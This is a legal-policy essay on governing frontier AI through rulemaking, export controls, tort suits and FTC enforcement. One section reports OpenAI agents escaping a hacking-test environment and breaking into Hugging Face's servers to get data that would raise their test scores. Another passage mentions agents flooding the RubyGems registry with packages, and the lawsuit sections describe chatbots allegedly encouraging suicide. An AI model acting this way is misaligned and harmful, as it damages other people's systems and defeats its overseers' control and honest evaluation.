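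The public had 30 days to comment. When an agency publishes the final rule, it must answer commenters' significant objections, but it does not have to do what they ask. A court can set the rule aside if the agency ignores a serious objection or adopts a text that nobody could have foreseen from the proposal. The court also checks whether the statute authorises the rule and whether the agency's reasons fit the evidence. Amending or repealing a rule normally requires the same steps. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that an agency changing its policy must give good reasons for the new policy, but does not have to prove that it is better than the old one.

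BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so BIS could have continued, but it no longer had an order to do so.

BIS had taken less than eleven months to get from the order to a proposal, which is quick. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average and ranged from about one year to nearly fourteen. Four years is also the length of a presidential term, so an administration that starts late may leave its successor an unfinished draft.

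### Skipping the comment period

The APA does not require public comment on rules about military or foreign affairs, an agency's own management, or government property, loans, grants, benefits or contracts. It also exempts rules that only interpret existing law, state a policy or organise internal procedure. For any other rule, the agency needs good cause to skip comment, meaning that comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

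The good cause exception might cover an urgent rule about a software flaw that attackers could exploit during the comment period. Judges read the exception narrowly, since almost any agency would prefer to move faster. Agencies that use it often issue an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public comments. Critics can still comment, but by then companies are already complying and officials have a published rule to defend.

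Export controls have a much wider exemption. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Commerce from the APA's comment requirement and its provisions on judicial review. A company can still claim that a control violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds the statute, but it can't make the usual argument that the agency acted arbitrarily. A published export rule is still general and public, as Fuller required, but it comes with much weaker procedural protections than other rules do.

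### Old statutes and new technology

No federal statute gives an agency general power over frontier AI, so agencies have to look for power in laws written for other purposes. Two Supreme Court decisions make this harder.

*Loper Bright* (2024) arose from a rule that made herring fishers pay for the government observers on their boats, though the fisheries statute did not mention such payments for those boats. The Court ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of statutes, but left agencies more room where Congress has expressly told them to define a term or has used a flexible word such as "appropriate". In those cases, judges check whether the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and reasoned soundly, but leave the choice to the agency.

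Under the major questions doctrine, an agency claiming a power of great economic and political significance needs clear authorisation from Congress. The Court applied the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), where the Environmental Protection Agency had read the phrase "best system of emission reduction" in the Clean Air Act as permission to move electricity generation away from coal. The Court was suspicious of this reading because the agency had found the power in a little-used provision and Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar programme.

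If the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decided that a 1938 ban on unfair business practices allowed it to license every frontier model before release, a judge would consider, without deferring to the FTC, whether releasing an unlicensed model is an unfair practice. The judge would also look for clear words authorising a licensing system for a whole industry, and would not find them. The 2024 reporting proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security had a better chance in court, because the Defense Production Act expressly allows the government to require reports and the proposal would not have stopped anyone from training a model. Its weak point was that the bureau would have used a power to study defence supply to ask every quarter whether models could replicate themselves.

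Supporters of the major questions doctrine argue that elected legislators should make the major decisions. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *West Virginia*, answered that Congress uses broad words so that agencies can deal with problems it did not foresee. Her argument is especially strong for AI, which no legislator could have named in 1938 or 1950.

BIS may soon test these limits. For years it advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have extended its authority. In November 2026 it issued a rule covering remote access anyway. The new control applies to data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes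 the rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's authority under the 2018 export statute. A challenger could cite BIS's earlier advice and its support for the bill. The government could reply that it is still controlling chips, but now based on how their owners use them. Courts have not settled how far the major questions doctrine applies to national security.

A legislature that wants an agency to regulate frontier AI should therefore state what the agency may regulate and what powers it has. It might write that the agency "shall by rule define the covered models by training compute or tested capability, and may raise or lower the thresholds". Under *Loper Bright*, a judge should respect a definition made under that clause. If lawmakers also want the agency to block releases, they should grant that power explicitly and state the grounds for using it, because a court is unlikely to infer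 it from a duty to report.

State legislatures face the same drafting problem, although state courts apply their own doctrines to state statutes. LawAI, a legal research institute, proposes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that California let its Office of Emergency Services add categories of reportable incident by regulation. The state could then broaden SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident, which may miss an attack like the one on Hugging Face, without passing a new bill each time.

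### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It required licences for exports of advanced AI chips and created a new control on the weights of the most advanced models. The control covered only certain closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private (Thompson Hine, *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule.

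On 13 May BIS announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* dates the rescission to that month. But Commerce later told GAO that it had only started rescinding the rule and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of rules in force. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) therefore treats the rule as still legally in effect a year after the announcement.

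Exporters thus had a binding rule that, according to a press release, nobody would apply. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) reports that an export adviser told a Commerce advisory committee in June 2025 that she would still advise clients to follow the published text. She had reason to be careful, since senior officials were promising more export enforcement and an agency can withdraw a press release more easily than a rule. The decision not to apply the rule clearly violated Fuller's eighth requirement, that officials apply the rules they have announced.

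Commerce took eighteen months to make its written rules match its practice. BusinessToday's *US withdraws proposed rule on global AI chip exports* (2026) reports that Commerce sent a draft replacement for interagency review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later without giving a reason. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration (Freifeld, 2026). The rule on remote access finally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. It also removed the control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

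GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy in Commerce's May 2025 press release was a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to submit new rules to both houses, which then have 60 days to use a fast procedure for disapproving them. Commerce argued that the press release was only a first step. GAO accepted this for the planned rescission but not for the order to stop enforcing, because that order covered every exporter and no further step was pending. The Act exempts rules addressed to an identified company, so a private order like the letter on Fable 5 would probably never have to go to Congress.

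The reporting proposal lapsed because it was unfinished, and the AI Diffusion Rule, though finished, lost its practical force when officials stopped applying it. No court struck down either one. The formal protections against repeal had little effect because export rules are exempt from most of them and judges seldom review a decision not to enforce a rule. A rule is more likely to last if someone outside the federal executive branch, such as a state attorney general or an injured customer, can also enforce it.

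### The European route

The EU AI Act sets out the main duties and leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts drafted the Code with input from developers, academics and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must show this another way.

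LawAI points out that neither the Code nor the Commission's guidelines bind companies or courts. They matter because only the Commission enforces these duties, and it has promised "increased trust" to developers that follow the Code. Because the Code is not binding, it is quicker to write than a binding rule, but less certain. For example, the Act defines a "serious incident" as one that causes death or serious harm to health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, which would leave out many cyberattacks. The guidelines and the Code add serious cybersecurity breaches, but a court could reject that reading.

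OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the Commission's AI Office, but did not report an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the duty to report may partly explain why the RubyGems incident went unreported.

The Commission can make binding changes to the Act's compute threshold through a delegated act. It consults experts from the member states and sends the text to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either body can block the change within three months, or six if it extends the period, and either can revoke the delegation. The US Congress has no equivalent power, because the Supreme Court ruled out vetoes by a single chamber in 1983. Congress can cancel a rule only by passing a resolution that the President signs or by overriding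 his veto, and a President will rarely sign a resolution cancelling a rule that his own administration has just made.

Delegated acts also avoid the problem of relying on an old statute, because the AI Act specifies the threshold and who may change it. The Commission cannot use them to add whatever duties it likes, since EU law reserves the essential elements of a subject for legislation.

### Presidential control after Trump v. Slaughter

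BIS has never been independent of the President, who can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce at any time. Congress gave other regulators more protection. It placed the FTC under five commissioners with seven-year terms and let the President remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 without citing any of these grounds, and Slaughter sued.

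On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that FTC commissioners' protection from removal was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, enforces them and sues companies, so the President must be able to remove its commissioners. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the historical evidence was far less clear than the majority claimed and that the decision unsettled more than a century of practice.

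The ruling concerns the FTC, but the President can probably now remove the leaders of dozens of similar agencies at will too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). But on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld removal protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's distinct history. The Court did not settle whether lower-ranking officials can be protected from removal.

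Presidents still cannot tell an agency to ignore its procedures. If a commissioner refuses to propose an AI rule, the President can replace her, but her successor must take comments, give reasons and defend the rule in court wherever the APA applies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned such general procedural laws. Congress could also require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts, although this would slow it down. A new federal AI commission could therefore have expert staff and strict procedures, but the President could probably still fire its leaders. The President cannot dismiss state regulators, such as the head of New York's new AI office.

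### Expertise, delay, capture and reversal

The 2024 proposal is a fair example of an agency using its expertise within legal limits. BIS published precise thresholds, explained why it wanted each kind of information, and asked whether quarterly reports were too frequent. The November 2026 rule is a worse example. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Those bodies have their own experts, but Congress directed the President to run export controls primarily through Commerce. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

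Disagreement inside the executive better explains the eighteen months between the press release and the formal rescission than comment periods do. Comment periods do cause delay, but BIS put both the AI Diffusion Rule and its replacement into force without waiting for comments, and the earlier draft replacement was never published. An exemption from the APA cannot remove disagreement inside the executive.

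Capture means that an industry gains enough influence over its regulator to make it serve the industry. Frontier AI is a likely setting for capture because a few companies hold much of the technical knowledge a regulator needs. TechRound links the May 2025 reversal to months of lobbying by chip designers and cloud companies, who warned that strict limits would send customers to Chinese suppliers. This is weak evidence of capture, since the new administration had its own objections to a Biden rule. The 2026 rule also imposes new licence requirements on chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which a captured agency would have little reason to do.

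Of the criticisms of agency rules, the American record best supports the one that they can be reversed. A developer that built a compliance programme in early 2025 for the control on exporting model weights spent money on a rule that BIS never enforced. The reversal also left Commerce with fewer public tools for a later emergency. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that, without broader safety rules for AI, the department may have no option except private directives to individual companies. When Commerce sent Anthropic its letter in June 2026, the control was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, but officials had been under instructions for thirteen months not to enforce it.

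## Private lawsuits and liability for harm

An injured person can sue an AI company even if no legislature has passed a law that mentions AI, because judges decide these suits under tort law, most of which comes from earlier court decisions. The Commerce Department stopped enforcing its own export rule with a press release, but it cannot stop these suits. The best-known suits come from families who blame a chatbot for a death. Companies have changed their products while these cases were pending, but the most prominent case settled before any appeals court ruled on the law.

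### What a plaintiff has to prove

Suppose a business's AI agent breaks into a hospital's network while carrying out a task, and the hospital has to cancel operations. If the hospital sues the developer for negligence, it must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The developer has a duty of care if it could have foreseen this kind of harm to people like the hospital's patients and staff. It breached the duty if it took less care than a reasonable company would have taken. To prove causation, the hospital must show that proper care would have prevented the break-in and that the link between the lack of care and the break-in is not too remote. The link can be too remote if, for example, a criminal's own decision came in between. Courts are also reluctant to compensate financial losses in negligence when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged.

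In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant breaches its duty of care by omitting a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Under this test, if $2 million of monitoring would have removed a 5% chance of a $100 million loss, omitting it was negligent, because the expected loss was $5 million. Courts rarely have such good estimates of the probability and size of a harm, or of how much a precaution would have reduced the risk.

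Product liability depends on the product rather than the company's conduct. The plaintiff must show a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. For a design defect, many courts ask whether a feasible alternative design would have been safer at reasonable cost, a test close to Hand's in practice. California also lets a plaintiff win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect.

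Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, people are liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful. The rule covers uncommon activities that stay very risky even when done with care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and a company blasting with dynamite, and argues that the law should treat the development of frontier AI in much the same way. Using a chatbot is now common, so his argument works better for training frontier models, which few companies do.

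A suit can affect a company long before a verdict. In discovery, the stage before trial, each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that discovery in California's suit against OpenAI could produce a fuller account of what happened. Much of that information stays private if the parties settle early. A settlement also creates no precedent, whereas an appeal court's decision binds the lower courts under it and shows other developers what the law requires.

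### Shavell's four factors

The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), identified four factors for choosing between liability and regulation.

Liability works well when companies understand a risk better than officials do, because a company that expects to pay for harm can look for the cheapest way to prevent it. Frontier developers test their own models and see how customers use them, so this factor mostly favours liability. But intelligence agencies may know more than developers do about what someone trying to build a bomb lacks. Developers' knowledge is also limited because, as Ball notes, researchers do not fully understand how these systems work or how to control them.

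A large developer can pay damages for one death or one hacked hospital, but no developer could pay for the harm from a pandemic. This is a reason to regulate catastrophic risks rather than rely on lawsuits alone.

**The chance of avoiding a lawsuit.** An AI company takes too little care if it expects its victims will never sue. Chat logs make it fairly easy for a family to link a death to a chatbot. But a business hit by malware may never learn which model helped write it, and people with small losses seldom sue.

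Liability costs little to administer when nothing goes wrong, while a regulator costs money every year. The saving is small for frontier AI because there are so few developers to regulate. Lawyers in a single hard-fought suit can work more hours than the Commerce Department expected all developers together to spend in a year complying with its 2024 proposed reporting rule.

Together the factors favour liability for ordinary injuries to identifiable people and regulation for catastrophes. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung reached a similar view, treating tort law as a "gap-filler" until regulators act. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), arguing that the core problem is developers imposing risks on others without paying for them, and that liability addresses this directly. His argument depends on making developers pay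 for harms larger than they can afford.

### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls a party judgment-proof if it cannot fully pay what a court orders it to pay. Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is 0.0001 × $1 trillion, or $100 million. A developer with $100 billion in assets can lose only those assets, so its own expected loss is 0.0001 × $100 billion, or $10 million. A $50 million precaution that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society, but the developer would save money by skipping it because the precaution costs more than the developer's own expected loss.

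In general, a company with assets *A* that has a probability *p* of causing harm *H* expects to pay *p* × min(*H*, *A*). Once the harm exceeds its assets, the company pays no more if the harm gets worse. Shavell (2005) adds that companies in this position also engage in the dangerous activity too often. If no precaution existed and the model would earn $40 million, the developer would still release it, even though the expected loss to society is $100 million. The calculation leaves out managers' consciences and fear of prison, so a real company may be more careful than it predicts.

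A legislature could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets, but few companies could meet a $1 trillion requirement. It could instead require insurance. If an insurer covered the full trillion and could check whether the developer had taken the precaution, it would charge about $100 million without the precaution and almost nothing with it, so the developer would buy the precaution. If the insurer could not check, the premium would be the same either way and the incentive would disappear.

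No insurer could pay out $1 trillion. In this example, the developer would need $400 billion of insurance on top of its own assets to break even on the precaution. American nuclear law, which combines private insurance with a pool funded by all reactor operators, provides roughly $16 billion per accident and caps liability at that amount.

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk in smaller cases, where they can still pay. Courts would add punitive damages to compensation to "pull forward" the liability that the developer would otherwise escape. Suppose the same careless practice also has a 1% chance of causing a $20 million accident. The developer currently escapes liability for $90 million of the expected catastrophic loss. If a court added $9 billion in punitive damages after the smaller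 accident, the developer would expect to pay 1% of that, or $90 million, so a $50 million precaution against both events would be worth buying.

A jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the true probability were 0.001%, the correct award would be $900 million, a tenth as much. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one would be 450 times the compensation. In 2007 it added that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Weil's proposal would therefore work only if judges accepted that the award charges the defendant for risk and does not punish past harm to others.

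Developers might also respond by preventing small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk, which would remove the public's early warnings. Weil accepts this possibility in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He would set high punitive damages only for accidents whose prevention also tends to prevent the catastrophe, but this would make the jury's task even harder. By February 2026, according to a talk notice from Harvard College (2026), his proposal combined punitive damages with strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

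### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's suit over the Character.AI app was the first major test of liability for chatbots. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. That October, she sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which had rehired the founders, in federal court in Florida.

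Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains that the motion relied on cases in which courts had dismissed claims against media companies over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. The company also argued that users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes.

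Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her ruling that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A failure to check users' ages would count as a defect in the app. An appeal court drew a similar distinction in 1991, when it refused to treat the ideas in a mushroom encyclopedia as a product after two people relied on the book to choose what to eat and became seriously ill. The distinction is harder to apply to chatbots, because developers design them to produce particular kinds of words.

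Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center. But she let the company assert its users' right to receive the output. Futurism reports that she dismissed Garcia's claims for intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed the product claims against all the defendants.

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) considers the ruling on speech a mistake. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the judge's analysis cursory. The critics' strongest argument is that readers can learn from a text or be persuaded by it regardless of who or what produced it. Garcia's side could reply that a company expresses no opinion when its software generates a sentence no employee chose or read. Even if the output is speech, a court might allow a claim over a missing age check.

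No appeal court ruled on the question. A defendant usually cannot appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. The defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The parties did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Conway's ruling may persuade other judges but does not bind them.

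### Raine v. OpenAI and later suits

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They say that ChatGPT gave their 16-year-old son detailed information about suicide and encouraged him, and that OpenAI sold a defective product without warning parents of dangers it knew about. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company in its answer to the lawsuit blames his "misuse" of the product, cites terms of service that forbid asking for advice on self-harm, and points to suicidal thoughts that began years before he used ChatGPT. The family's lawyer replied that Raine had used ChatGPT in the way its developers had programmed it to act.

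That history does not necessarily defeat the claim. A defendant can be liable for making an existing danger worse, but the family still has to prove that a safer chatbot would probably have prevented the harm. A judge may also give little weight to a contract term barring a teenager in crisis from asking about suicide.

Later suits extend the same theories to adults and to people who never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and both estates allege that ChatGPT had fed his paranoid delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside her estate's state case, which had been consolidated with a dozen others (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The ruling concerned duplicate proceedings and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*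 (IT-Online, 2026) describes three more suits from October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two alleging that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT caused psychosis. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

In October 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It still maintained that ChatGPT is not a product, and it argued that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on 25 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). No chatbot suit over a death appears to have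 reached a verdict.

Both companies have changed their products. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits* reports that Character.AI said it barred minors from its platform in October 2025. Thubron reports that after the Raine suit OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, but relaxed some mental-health restrictions a month later. Legislators and regulators were also pressing both companies, so the suits were probably only part of the reason for these changes. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early rulings like Conway's may give plaintiffs false hope, but also that plaintiffs' lawyers might overrun the AI industry.

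### Who can sue over the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 raises a different problem, because no customer was involved. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when some of its AI agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. They were looking for data that would improve their test scores. About 700 agents took part.

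| Possible plaintiff | Likely claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | State and federal computer-crime statutes that let victims sue, or negligence | Proving that OpenAI knew of or intended the access; for negligence, showing more than financial loss |
| Hugging Face's users | Negligence or invasion of privacy | Proving that the agents took their data and that this harmed them |
| An advocacy group | An injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law | Proving that the group itself lost money or property |

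Tyler Whitmer, the founder of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), says in California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) that Hugging Face has the clearest injury but indicated that it would not sue. Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power. Liability depends on a victim having a reason to sue, and a company that needs good relations with a larger one may prefer to negotiate.

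LASST instead sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September 2026. It seeks an order barring OpenAI from accessing other people's computers without permission, but no damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST was not hacked, but it says it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, provided that the group suing had not spent the money on the lawsuit itself.

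The state's anti-hacking statute covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer, or causes access to it, without permission. OpenAI can argue that no employee knew what the agents were doing. LASST argues that employees acted with actual knowledge or wilful blindness, because OpenAI switched off safeguards and gave the agents tasks they could not solve as intended (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars a defendant that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). Even with that defence barred, LASST must still prove knowledge.

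In a suit filed on 12 November 2026, nonprofits went much further, asking a California court to freeze the development of advanced AI at five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). Courts can forbid harm before it happens, but granting this request would mean a single judge was setting policy for a whole industry.

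### Tobacco, opioids and regulation by litigation

Critics use the term "regulation by litigation" for lawsuits that set policy a legislature has not adopted. Tobacco is the best-known American example. Smokers began suing cigarette makers in 1954 and won almost nothing for about forty years, largely because juries blamed them for choosing to smoke. OpenAI relies on a similar intuition when it argues misuse in the Raine case, though a child is harder to blame.

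Lawsuits against tobacco companies became more likely to succeed once states began suing, in 1994, to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Discovery in Minnesota's case produced more than 30 million pages of documents, including evidence of what the companies had known about addiction and cancer. In 1998 the largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using cartoon characters and most outdoor advertising. The lawsuits restricted cigarette marketing more than a decade before the Food and Drug Administration could, because Congress did not give the agency power over tobacco until 2009.

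The tobacco settlement was less successful as policy. Manufacturers raised prices, so smokers paid much of the cost, and states spent most of the money on things other than preventing smoking. No legislature had voted on the settlement, but states passed laws requiring payments from manufacturers that had not signed it, to protect those that had.

Opioid suits were faster but still came too late for many people. Purdue Pharma launched the painkiller OxyContin in 1996, and the main wave of suits by states and local governments began about twenty years later, after hundreds of thousands of overdose deaths. Drug makers, distributors and pharmacies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion. The largest distributors also agreed to pool their shipment data so that suspicious orders would show up. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, after its owners, the Sackler family, had taken about $11 billion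 out of the company. Owners can thus worsen the judgment-proof problem by withdrawing money before claims arrive.

Both histories support using litigation to uncover what companies know and to address harm that accumulates while legislators do nothing. Chatbot injuries fit that pattern reasonably well, but a catastrophic cyberattack does not, because the first incident might itself be the disaster. Settlements also vary in how much other companies can learn from them. Any competitor could read the terms of the tobacco agreement, while other developers can learn almost nothing from the Garcia settlement about what they must do.

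### Ball's exchange of certification for protection

Ball would reduce developers' exposure to tort suits in return for closer supervision. Under his proposal, the government would authorise private bodies to check whether developers that choose to join meet a heightened standard of care. If a developer passed, injured people could not bring tort claims against it over its customers' misuse of its models, although civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Each would certify the whole company, including its research practices and internal models, because developers now update individual models almost weekly.

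This protection might block claims like the shooting suits in Florida. In Raine's case, the parties would have to argue over whether a teenager's conversations with ChatGPT were misuse at all. OpenAI would get no protection for the Hugging Face break-in, because its own agents did it during its own test. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 offered a weaker form of the same exchange.

The main advantage of Ball's proposal is predictability. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer may learn what reasonable care required only after a jury decides that it fell short. A certifying body can publish its standard beforehand and revise it as models change, which serves Fuller's requirements of clarity and prospectivity better than a series of verdicts does.

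This predictability would often leave victims of misuse without full compensation, since the person who misused the model can seldom afford the damages. Competition among certifiers could also lower standards, because developers may prefer the most lenient certifier. Ball recognises the danger of a "race to the bottom" and proposes safeguards against it.

Protection from tort suits is also worth least to a developer for the largest risks. In the trillion-dollar example, the developer's expected liability was $10 million, so it would spend no more than that on extra safety to escape liability. The developer has a stronger reason to join if it faces ordinary lawsuits that it can afford to lose but would rather avoid.

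## Government investigations and lawsuits

Government lawyers can act even when the victim, like Hugging Face, does not want to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce broad laws against unfair or deceptive business practices and can often get a company to change what it does before a judge rules. The Justice Department, by contrast, has sued to stop a state from enforcing its own AI law.

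### From a demand for documents to a consent order

An FTC investigation usually becomes serious when the agency sends a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony. The company's lawyers negotiate deadlines and scope with the agency's staff and can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company still refuses to answer, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to order it to comply. Judges rarely refuse if the subject is within the agency's authority and the documents are relevant.

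The FTC can demand a wide range of information. In October 2026, it ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay, in a study separate from its AI safety probe. It defined documents to include material on ChatGPT and Claude, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*.

A government demand for information can affect a company's behaviour before anyone accuses it of wrongdoing. The company has to keep records it might otherwise have deleted, and its managers know that government lawyers may read their messages. The company may also fix a practice early to improve its bargaining position.

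The staff can then drop the matter, recommend a lawsuit or negotiate a consent order. A company that agrees to a consent order accepts restrictions, normally without admitting that it broke the law. The commissioners vote on the agreement, take public comments for 30 days and then decide whether to make it final. Orders commonly last 20 years, during which the company must keep records and report on its compliance. In privacy and security cases, the company often must also pay an outside assessor.

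A consent order also exposes the company to larger penalties. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair and deceptive practices, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of an order. An order can also cover AI models. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had built with its users' photos.

### Regulation by enforcement

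Critics accuse an agency of "regulation by enforcement" when it sets policy through cases against particular companies instead of writing a rule first. They object that a company learns what the law requires only when the agency accuses it of breaking the law. If so, the practice fails Fuller's requirements that laws be made public and apply only to future conduct. Settlements make this worse, because no judge decides whether the agency read the law correctly.

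Agencies can answer part of this objection. The Supreme Court held in 1947 that an agency may develop policy case by case, since it can't foresee every problem and may know too little about a new one to write a sound rule. Negligence law develops in much the same way. The privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that lawyers study FTC settlements much as they study precedents, so other companies learn from them.

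Appeal courts have given the objection some weight. In 2015 the hotel company Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told it what data security the law required. It lost, because the statute's test of costs and benefits had given it fair notice. But in 2018 another appeal court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a "reasonable" security programme, because the order was too vague for a judge to enforce. An FTC order that only required OpenAI to keep its test environments reasonably secure might fail for the same reason. The FTC would have to specify measures, such as disconnecting hacking tests from the internet.

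The FTC's case against Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing assistant, shows how unstable this kind of policy can be. One Rytr feature wrote detailed customer reviews from a few words of input, and some subscribers used it to produce tens of thousands of reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of giving its users the means to deceive consumers. Rytr agreed to stop offering any service for generating reviews, and the order became final that December.

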